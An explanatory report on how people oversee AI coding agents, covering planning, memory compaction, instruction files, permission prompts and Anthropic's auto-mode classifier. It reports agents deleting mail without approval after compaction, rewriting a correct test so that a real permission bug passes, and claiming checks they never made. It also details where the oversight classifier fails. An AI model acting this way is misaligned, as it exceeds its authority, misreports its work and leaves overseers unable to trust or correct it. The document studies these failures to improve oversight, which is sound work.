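# Human verification, memory and oversight of AI agents, and whether they can scale

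## What people do when an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal a person has set, using ordinary software tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a company's expenses system. It works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it has finished or needs an answer from a person. In the paper's example, the agent reads the amount off each photo of a traveller's receipts, assigns a category and submits the claim. When the expenses system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent has no record of the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expenses policy from the company's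 shared drive.

A run is one stretch of such work, from the request to the delivered result. Oversight is everything people do to direct an agent, notice its failures and correct them. It includes verification, which means finding out whether an action or a result is correct and is what the person wanted. Both depend on context, meaning the facts, decisions and constraints the agent needs for the task, whether they are written down or only in somebody's head. In the receipts example, the nightly cap is context, letting the agent open the shared drive is a judgement, and somebody in accounts will presumably verify the claim before paying it.

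Researchers have mostly measured this work among programmers, who took up agents first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent). Software engineering accounted for almost half of them, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

### One run, from request to result

Suppose a small firm's web shop adds sales tax at its home country's rate. When the firm starts selling abroad, its one developer asks a coding agent to make the shop charge the delivery country's rate instead.

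The agent begins by reading. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together. In the shop's code, the agent can find every place where the program calculates tax. It cannot learn from the code whether the website's prices already include tax, in which countries the firm is registered, or when the new rates take effect. The accountant knows these things, and the developer may too. If neither includes them in the request, the agent will either ask or make a plausible guess.

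Next, the firm has to choose between keeping a table of tax rates in its own database and paying an outside service to calculate the tax on each order. Either would work, and the decision depends on money and on who will keep the rates up to date, so it is the firm's to make. Agents often leave such choices to the user. Anthropic examined half a million completed turns of Claude Code, where a turn runs from a user's message to the agent's next stop. The agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and ask for approval (11%). When people interrupted the agent, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

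Once the developer and the agent agree on a plan, the agent edits the files, runs the shop's tests, reads the failures and edits again. The developer can watch or do something else. But adding a column to the live database of orders needs a decision beforehand, so the agent may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit, but it doesn't save copies of remote databases or live websites. Whoever approves the database change therefore needs to get it right the first time or have a backup.

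Finally, the agent reports that it has made the change and that all the tests pass. It may have written some of those tests itself, using the same assumptions as in the code. Suppose it rounds the tax on each item, while the accountant rounds once per invoice. Some invoices will be off by a cent, but no test will fail, and only somebody who knows the accountant's rule will notice. The developer might place a trial order to a foreign address and compare the invoice with the accountant's hand calculation. Writing down the rounding rule would also help, since each new Claude Code session starts without the conversations from earlier ones.

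Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around ten agent actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. These figures give a fair rough picture of the division of labour, although they rest on a model's reading of transcripts from one company's product. Execution decisions can still matter to the firm. Rounding per item, for example, would probably count as execution, but it can change what a customer pays.

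### Four forms of oversight work

The web shop is hypothetical, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports what real developers say they do. The researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, choosing only those who had some experience with agents and used them at least weekly in their jobs. Twelve used them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers asked what each person did before, during and after a run, without defining oversight, and sorted the answers into four forms of work.

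Developers exercise a priori control before they hand over any particular task. It covers settings for how much the agent may do alone, lists of things it must never delete, and a file of standing instructions about the project, which one participant called "the most important asset". Another participant had kept the default settings.

Co-planning means settling the goal and the approach with the agent before it starts. Developers drafted and revised plans, split large tasks into pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the core of the code themselves. One developer learned to do this after finding that the agent, left to itself, would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one elsewhere hours later.

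Real-time monitoring means watching the agent's actions or written reasoning as it works, and stopping it when it strays. Post hoc review means reading, testing and correcting the result, and interviewees discussed it more than anything else. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, and several used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct.

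In the web shop, a standing rule against touching the live database would be a priori control, choosing between a rate table and an outside service would be co-planning, and the trial order would be post hoc review. Much of the work of oversight therefore happens before the agent acts, whereas earlier research mostly treated oversight as watching and checking.

The participants hardly ever monitored an agent in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because people working on production software mostly delegated jobs that an agent finished within a minute, so there was little to watch. Usage records from the following months only partly fit that explanation. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code still lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced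 users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that some of them were watching.

The sample has other limits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and most worked at well-funded firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. The researchers also acknowledge that the four categories partly reflect their questions about before, during and after. The interviews show that developers do these four kinds of work, but 17 interviews are too few to establish how common each kind is or how many failures it catches.

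### What a person needs in order to oversee an agent

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) name four conditions for oversight to work. The person must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time when it fails. They set these conditions because someone who gives an agent a goal delegates discretion as well as labour. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap".

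A computational biology laboratory tested agents on routine analyses, including one that used video of fruit flies recorded while a small light went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its figures were within the accepted tolerance, and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. When they went through its steps, they found that it had used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but the same procedure would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

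The scientists caught the error because they knew how the laboratory calculates such averages and could compare that method with a record of the steps. Passi and Singh emphasise knowledge and observation because a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders had mostly provided ways to intervene and some control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. A full record can be too long to serve as that account. In a study they cite, the five specialised agents that make up Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, and anyone checking the answer by its steps had to read 7,230 words.

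Passi and Singh argue for the four conditions from fieldwork and did not measure how much each contributes. The conditions still help locate a failure. For example, a developer who has never heard of the accountant's rounding rule lacks knowledge that better logs or a bigger stop button will not supply.

### Why the overseer may be unprepared

People can also lose these conditions after having had them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Loss of situation awareness occurs when people move from doing a task to watching it and no longer perceive and understand the state of the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents cause both. An agent's user has to get the task done while guarding against the agent's mistakes, and the desire to finish is a constant reason to rush the checking.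 One developer in the Microsoft interviews had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit".

The worry is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits automate what they can and leave the operator to do the rest, which is usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

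Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may now be inexperienced. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The operator also needs to understand what the plant is doing at that moment. In plants that people ran by hand, operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to gain that understanding, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

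Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Firms install the system because it does the job better than the operator. When it decides faster and on more information than a person can handle, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Automation thus leaves operators least prepared when they are most needed, and they get less practice as it improves. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

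Only some of this applies to agents. A pilot has to make decisions while the aircraft is flying, but the developer of the web shop can take a day to review finished code. The half-hour limit therefore applies far more to live monitoring than to later review. The operator's lack of a mental picture of the plant is closer to what happens with agents. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt distant from code they had not written, and one spent a good while working out how to change something as small as a font size.

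Whether the loss is lasting is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but part of their evidence for declining skill comes from self-reports and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so the size of the effect on people who oversee agents remains uncertain. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the laboratory study, so the agreement among the three works is weaker support than agreement among three separate teams would be.

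### Three ways in which oversight may have to scale

By late 2026 agents could do far more than the minute-long jobs described in those interviews. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, and installs and tests software. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks on an ordinary computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on this index. Anthropic also reports that Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

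These abilities make oversight harder in different ways. One is that agents take more actions per run. A person can read ten actions one by one, but few people will read a record of several hundred to the end. Even a reviewer who is competent to judge each step may not have the time.

Another is more agents per person. Claude Code can already pass parts of a task to subagents, which are additional copies of the model that work in parallel, and a user can also start several separate runs. Even if each run is short and simple, the person has to remember what each one was for and choose which to look at while the others continue.

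Some work exceeds the reviewer's skill. The developer who released the Go feature had read all of it but was still, in his words, "not a judge of Go". More time would have helped him only if he had used it to learn the language. Otherwise, someone or something that can recognize errors in that subject has to do the checking. A computer program can check each step of a proof in Lean, but no program can check the web shop's rounding rule until a person who knows the rule writes one.

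## Briefing the agent and keeping its memory

The developer can give the agent the accountant's rounding rule by typing it into the request, settling it with the agent while they plan, or keeping it in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. Otherwise the agent has to guess. Whoever briefs an agent has to choose which facts to pass on, then make sure that the agent still has them and that they are still true hours or months later.

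### How much to specify

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it was hard to judge how much detail to give an agent. Experienced programmers follow many requirements they seldom write down, such as making code secure, fast and easy for a colleague to change later. A human colleague would infer most of these, but an agent may not. One developer, though, kept telling the agent to use Python, which seemed too obvious to need saying.

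Another developer gave the example of a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might write a program for exactly that trip, when a good program would also take the length of the stop as an input. The request describes one journey but leaves out what the program is for. Adding detail can help, but developers couldn't tell beforehand when writing the instructions would take more effort than the agent saved. One compared a good prompt to a story in which each condition has to lead to the right consequence, and said he had perhaps 15 seconds to compose it.

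Planning with the agent reveals some of the missing detail. Developers asked it why it wanted two classes where one might do, or why it had arranged the folders a certain way. One developer wrote a specification, had an agent research the problem and explain it back, asked further questions, then had a final agent condense everything into a prompt for the coding agent. In the web shop, a plan might include the line "treat listed prices as excluding tax". If that is wrong, the developer can correct one sentence before the agent repeats the mistake in a dozen files.

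Splitting the task leaves the agent fewer decisions to make in each piece. When a developer asks for one function and specifies its inputs and outputs, the agent has little room to go wrong, and the change touches few files. The shop's developer could ask first for a table of rates, then for the tax calculation, then for the new invoice. Somebody still has to keep the pieces consistent, though. The rounding rule matters to both the calculation and the invoice, so a developer who gives them to separate runs has to state the rule in each.

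Writing a good brief is worth the effort because correcting an agent partway through a task often fails. One developer found that giving an agent the right context after it had gone wrong didn't fix the problem, so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Agents have improved since these interviews and probably need less guidance on routine points, but they still need the facts that the code doesn't contain.

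### What the user's knowledge adds

Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions gives some idea of how much the user's own knowledge matters. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent the user. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she specified exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and caught the case the script got wrong.

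In a typical novice session, each user message led to about five agent actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. The analysts also counted "verified" successes, in which a model judged that the user had reached the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. They compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. Novices reached verified success 15% of the time, while users rated intermediate or higher did so 28–33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without having produced any code, compared with 5–7% of the others.

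Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough. Being a programmer mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs. For the shop's tax rules, it may therefore be worth having the accountant help write the request.

The comparison doesn't prove that expertise causes success. The models based both ratings on the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly could have made its user look more expert. Also, nobody checked the work after the session ended, so a session that produced the wrong rounding but passed all its tests could have counted as a verified success.

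### Why an agent forgets

At each step, an agent's software sends the language model the text it needs to continue, because the model doesn't remember a session the way a person remembers a conversation. This text includes the user's messages, the files the agent has opened, the commands it has run and their output. The context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), limits how much of this text the model can take into account at once.

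Long runs can overflow a model's context window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models with windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens on tasks in which a single run can produce several hundred thousand. When a session nearly fills the window, typically at 90–95%, most widely used coding agents ask a model to summarise the work so far, then discard the older text and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found seven compaction strategies.

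*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) analyses two limits of the procedure. The model writes the summary before the next request arrives, so it has to predict which details will matter. The second summary starts from the first, so any detail the first left out is lost unless the agent can recover it from elsewhere, such as a file.

When the session ends, the summary is lost too. The next session begins with an empty context window, apart from any files the software loads into it.

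### What the summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions, had one model extract 269 requirements that users had stated, and had another check which ones survived the next summary. About 81% survived, but the losses were uneven. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent should leave alone. The likely reason is that the agent can reread a half-built feature in the code, while an instruction to keep away from the payment module leaves no trace there.

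The losses also accumulate. In one set of tests, the researchers gave agents three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth omitted about two, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The losses varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped nearly all three. For the newer models, task scores hardly changed with how often the agent summarised, so an agent can keep performing well on a task after losing the rules it was given.

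In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest messages to delete, but not to act until the user told it to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, the user sent a short message such as "continue", and in 30 sessions the agent deleted mail without approval. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

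In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, which included chat and research tasks, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, compared with 81% in real coding sessions. They mostly used small open models and in several tests stitched unrelated conversations together, which probably explains much of the gap. Keeping the user's constraints in a separate list and attaching it to every summary preserved more than 90% of them.

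A summary can also turn an open question into a settled one. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which an agent had found a way to clean up text copied from a terminal program and decided to build it, but compaction came before it had written the code. When they restarted the session from that moment without compaction, the agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs. After the software's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35.

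The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarising model couldn't see. The summaries presented the unfinished investigation as a finding that the method was impossible, and the agent then treated that finding as its own. In one run it wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" something it had never established. The researchers' own alternative to the default summary, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word, preserved the plan in 24 of 35 runs. This is one case with one small model, although a larger model, GPT-6.1 Terra, did even worse with the default summary and kept the plan in none of 20 runs. In the original session, the agent told the user, played by another model, that the method could not work, and found it again only after the user objected.

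### Who keeps the record

Because neither the window nor the summary is a dependable store, people keep the important facts in one of three other places.

| Where the fact is | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Who has to keep it correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own messages | The user, each time | Until a summary omits it or the session ends | The user, from memory |
| An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The user or the team | Until somebody edits the file | Whoever changes the code or the rule |
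| The agent's own notes | The agent | Until the agent or the user changes them | The user, who has to open and read them |

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a page in the Claude Code documentation, recommends adding a fact to the instruction file when the agent repeats a mistake or the user retypes a correction from the last session. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file after each compaction, but an instruction given only in conversation can be lost.

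Teams usually store the instruction file with the code, where colleagues can see who changed a line and when. The agent's notes get less scrutiny. Claude Code decides what to save and loads the first 200 lines of its index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less, into every session. The notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent doesn't have them and a colleague reviewing the project won't see them.

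Anthropic describes both the file and the notes as context that the model tries to follow, so neither can stop the agent from taking an action. For rules that must always hold, Anthropic recommends settings that block the action. The shop's rule against touching the live database belongs in those settings, with a line in the file to explain it.

### Whether instruction files improve the work

More than 60,000 public code projects had adopted such instruction files by early 2026, on the advice of the companies that make the agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help. The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file, and added the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a standard set from popular projects that had none. Four combinations of agent and model attempted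 the tasks with no file, with a file the agent had generated, and, where one existed, with the developers' file.

The files made no significant difference to how many tasks the agents solved. The success rate fell by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks with generated files, and rose by 2.4% with the developers' files, but these changes could be chance. The developers' files did, however, do significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files raised the cost of a run by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

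The files did change how the agents worked. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but it didn't bring the agents any sooner to the relevant code, which they could find by searching.

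*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result with newer models. Khatri ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 17, all from three Python projects, for 288 scored runs. The agents had either no instruction file, the file's full text in every prompt, or a set of reference pages they could consult. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs with no file and 56% with either the full text or the reference pages. Codex passed 59% with no file, 57% with the full text and 53% with the reference pages.

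Khatri then looked at the runs that had nearly passed. In one, the agent should have refreshed a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent knew the rule but implemented the check incorrectly. He concluded that the agents lacked skill at the job, which no project description would have supplied. His sample is too small to settle the matter. By his own calculation, it had a 57% chance of detecting an improvement of 30 percentage points, and detecting one of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks.

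Both studies also counted a task as solved when the tests passed, which leaves out much of what these files are for. A file that stops an agent from using the wrong style of logging, or from changing a module that another team owns, wouldn't affect that score. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite each task as a detailed specification, so the agent already had most of what it needed. Khatri did find one benefit of another kind, in a project whose file contained a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished sooner. So the evidence supports a short file of commands and rules that the agent couldn't discover for itself, and gives little reason to include a generated overview of the code.

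The length and arrangement of the file may matter less than people assume. Anthropic advises keeping it under 200 lines, but McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found no detectable effect from the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule, the number of files, or even a contradictory rule in a second file. He tested Claude Code in 1,650 sessions with a trivial rule, to begin each new function with a certain comment. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote in a session, though the decline was uneven and depended on the task. The results might differ for a harder rule. Still, a reviewer would do well to check the last functions in a session as carefully as the first.

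### When the file is out of date

A file that agents follow can do harm once it is wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite two surveys of how often people maintain these files. In 441 company repositories (the stores in which teams keep a project's code), developers had never changed 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools after adding them. In 356 public repositories, a checking program found that 23.0% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. The first figure suggests that few people go back to check the files, though an unchanged file isn't necessarily wrong, since a good rule can stay as it is for years.

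Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated file by building 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require plain print statements while every module used a logging library. They had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each project, for 320 runs in all. In half the runs, the user's personal instruction file had one extra sentence.

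Without that sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but still followed the file for 86% of its choices in those runs. Codex seldom mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

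The extra sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever code and documentation disagree, and to list each disagreement in its final reply. With it, 91.4% of choices matched the code, no agent rewrote existing modules, and the tests passed in every run. Xu and Wu explain that the software gives the model the instruction file as an instruction, but the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The added sentence is itself an instruction, and it gives the code priority.

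The fix takes only one extra sentence, but it is meant for cases where the file is outdated, the only situation Xu and Wu tested. If a team has decided to replace its print statements with logging, written the new rule in the file, and converted a tenth of the code, an agent with the extra sentence might copy the old convention into every new module. Only the team knows which way the project is moving. The instruction to list disagreements is useful in either case, because the list shows the team which lines to look at.

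Someone still has to act on the list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining these files as carefully as any other configuration, and gives examples of its author failing to do so, including a guide to a library of agent skills that contained three different counts of the skills. For the web shop, it is probably simplest for whoever changes a convention to update the file at the same time, and for whoever reviews the code to review the file with it.

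### Notes that the agent writes for itself

An agent that keeps its own notes saves the user from writing them, but it can generalize too broadly from a particular case. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent that had repaired ten outdated tests and noted that in such cases it should fix the test and leave the code alone. It then encountered a real bug in a permission check. With the note, it rewrote a correct test to accept that a user with an unknown role could delete data, even though it had noticed the bug. Without the note, it left the test failing and reported the problem.

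The same thing happened when agents judged arguments. One agent saved a user's request for strict grading as a note and later dismissed a sound business argument as a straw man, though it praised the same move without the note. A note from a request for blunt criticism led another agent to mark down an olympiad proof that human graders had given full marks. All these requests were harmless, and the users had no reason to suspect that the agent would apply them elsewhere.

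*MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 coding tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without any memory. When the agent had access to one of five memory systems, the researchers traced 115 failures to what it had stored. In these failures, the agent typically applied an old solution without checking whether it fitted the new task.

Deleting a doubtful note from an agent's memory is not always enough. In 150 cases in *StateWise* (2026), agents reached the correct outcome 80.7% of the time when one key record was right and 45.3% when it was removed, which was only slightly better than when it was wrong. The person who removes a false note therefore also has to supply the true fact. Even then, the agent may not use it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a tool-using agent retrieved the correct value from memory in 55 episodes but did not act on it in 25 of them.

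### Recording a decision with its reason

An instruction file works well for rules and commands. The shop's file could contain the command that runs the tests, the rule that the program rounds tax once per invoice, and an example that makes the rule exact. At a 20% tax rate, three items priced at €0.99 before tax each carry 19.8 cents of tax. Rounding the tax on each item gives a total of 60 cents, while rounding once for the invoice gives 59.

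Reasons and rejected options are more likely to go unwritten, because the work can continue without them for a while. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), a practitioner's guide, compares a bare instruction to use a certain format for error messages with one that explains which part other programs read, which part people read, and which details must stay in internal logs. A later contributor can only follow the bare instruction, but can use the explanation to decide what to do when the requirements change.

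The choice between a table of tax rates and an outside service shows how this might work in the web shop. The developer could record it like this:

> **Decision (10 December 2026):** Keep tax rates in our own database table.
> **Reason:** We sell to four countries, and their rates seldom change.
> **Rejected:** An outside tax service, which would work but charges for every order.
> **Owner:** The accountant checks the rates. The developer maintains the table.
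> **Review:** 1 June 2027, or before we sell to a fifth country.

Suppose the firm decides in April to sell to 15 more countries. If the file said only "use the rate table", an agent would probably add 15 rows, and perhaps nobody would ask who would keep the rates for all 19 countries up to date. With the full record, the agent or the developer can see that the reason for the choice no longer holds and that the choice is due for review. The record also includes the rejected option, so nobody has to research it from the beginning or thinks the service was rejected because it didn't work, when it was too expensive. The agent can't decide whether the firm should now pay for the service, so it needs the owner's name to know whom to ask.

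Such a record takes a few minutes to write and would be excessive for most decisions. It is useful for decisions that are hard to reverse or that look wrong to someone who doesn't know the reason. The full text would take up space in the file that the agent loads every session, so it can go in a separate file of decisions, with a one-line rule in the loaded file that refers to it.

Some needs aren't written in any file because nobody has noticed them yet. The developer may not learn that business customers need their tax numbers on invoices until a customer sends one back.

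## Approving and interrupting an agent while it works

An agent will propose some actions that nobody foresaw, however good the brief. Halfway through the web shop's tax change, it may propose a command that adds a column to the live orders database. The developer can approve or reject such commands one at a time, decide on whole groups of them in advance, or let a program decide.

### Five ways to decide what an agent may do

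| Choice | What it protects against | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Any harm the user can recognise from the prompt | Constant interruptions, and attention that fades |
| Allow listed actions | Harmful actions that are not on the list | Time to write a narrow list |
| Confine the agent to a sandbox | Damage outside the sandbox, even if nobody notices the action | Setting up access for each new tool |
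| Let a classifier decide | Actions the classifier judges destructive or beyond the request | Some harmless actions blocked, some harmful ones missed |
| Remove the checks | Nothing | No effort until something goes wrong |

An allow rule names actions that the agent may take without asking, such as running the shop's tests. Narrower rules protect the user better. A rule that allows any Python program is almost the same as having no check, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

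A sandbox is a closed-off environment where the agent can reach only the files and websites the user has opened to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* rates it as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The agent can also do damage inside the sandbox.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can review and undo such edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web requests, go to the classifier. Its fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flags. Both stages see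 the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade them to allow an action. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

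Some users turn the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and counted 105 in which user review played a part. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without asking. In 31, a prompt had shown the user a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Why people approve almost everything

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that they review plans more carefully.

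That is probably right, although people also reject sound plans because they prefer another approach, whereas few have preferences about how an agent lists a folder. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits come with far more information.

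Developers' own accounts also point to habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people are more likely to under-report than to exaggerate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". In a smaller study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

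Choosing "Always Allow" does more damage than carelessly approving one action because it also approves later ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic estimates the share with a rule allowing any command at 5%, and the share with rules as broad as the Python one at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

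Without a classifier, then, many users would review very little. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if a firm's staff approve actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy states.

### The experiment with planted commands

Approval rates can't show how many dangerous commands people catch, because nobody knows how many of the commands were dangerous. Anthropic therefore planted dangerous commands in a coding study. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

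The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

A cautious firm might want both checks. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers are calculated by subtraction.

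| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which raised detection by 0.6 percentage points, and they had to answer every prompt to do it. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The testers were therefore more likely to miss a command if the classifier had missed it too.

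This result reflects how these testers behaved, and a more attentive reviewer could add much more. A reviewer who caught 60% of the commands that the classifier missed would raise the combined rate to 95.6%.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not risking projects of their own. Developers at work may take more care, and 76.6% of those whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But developers also have deadlines, which push them to take less care. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a developer would catch in their own code, though the fall during a session fits what developers say about themselves.

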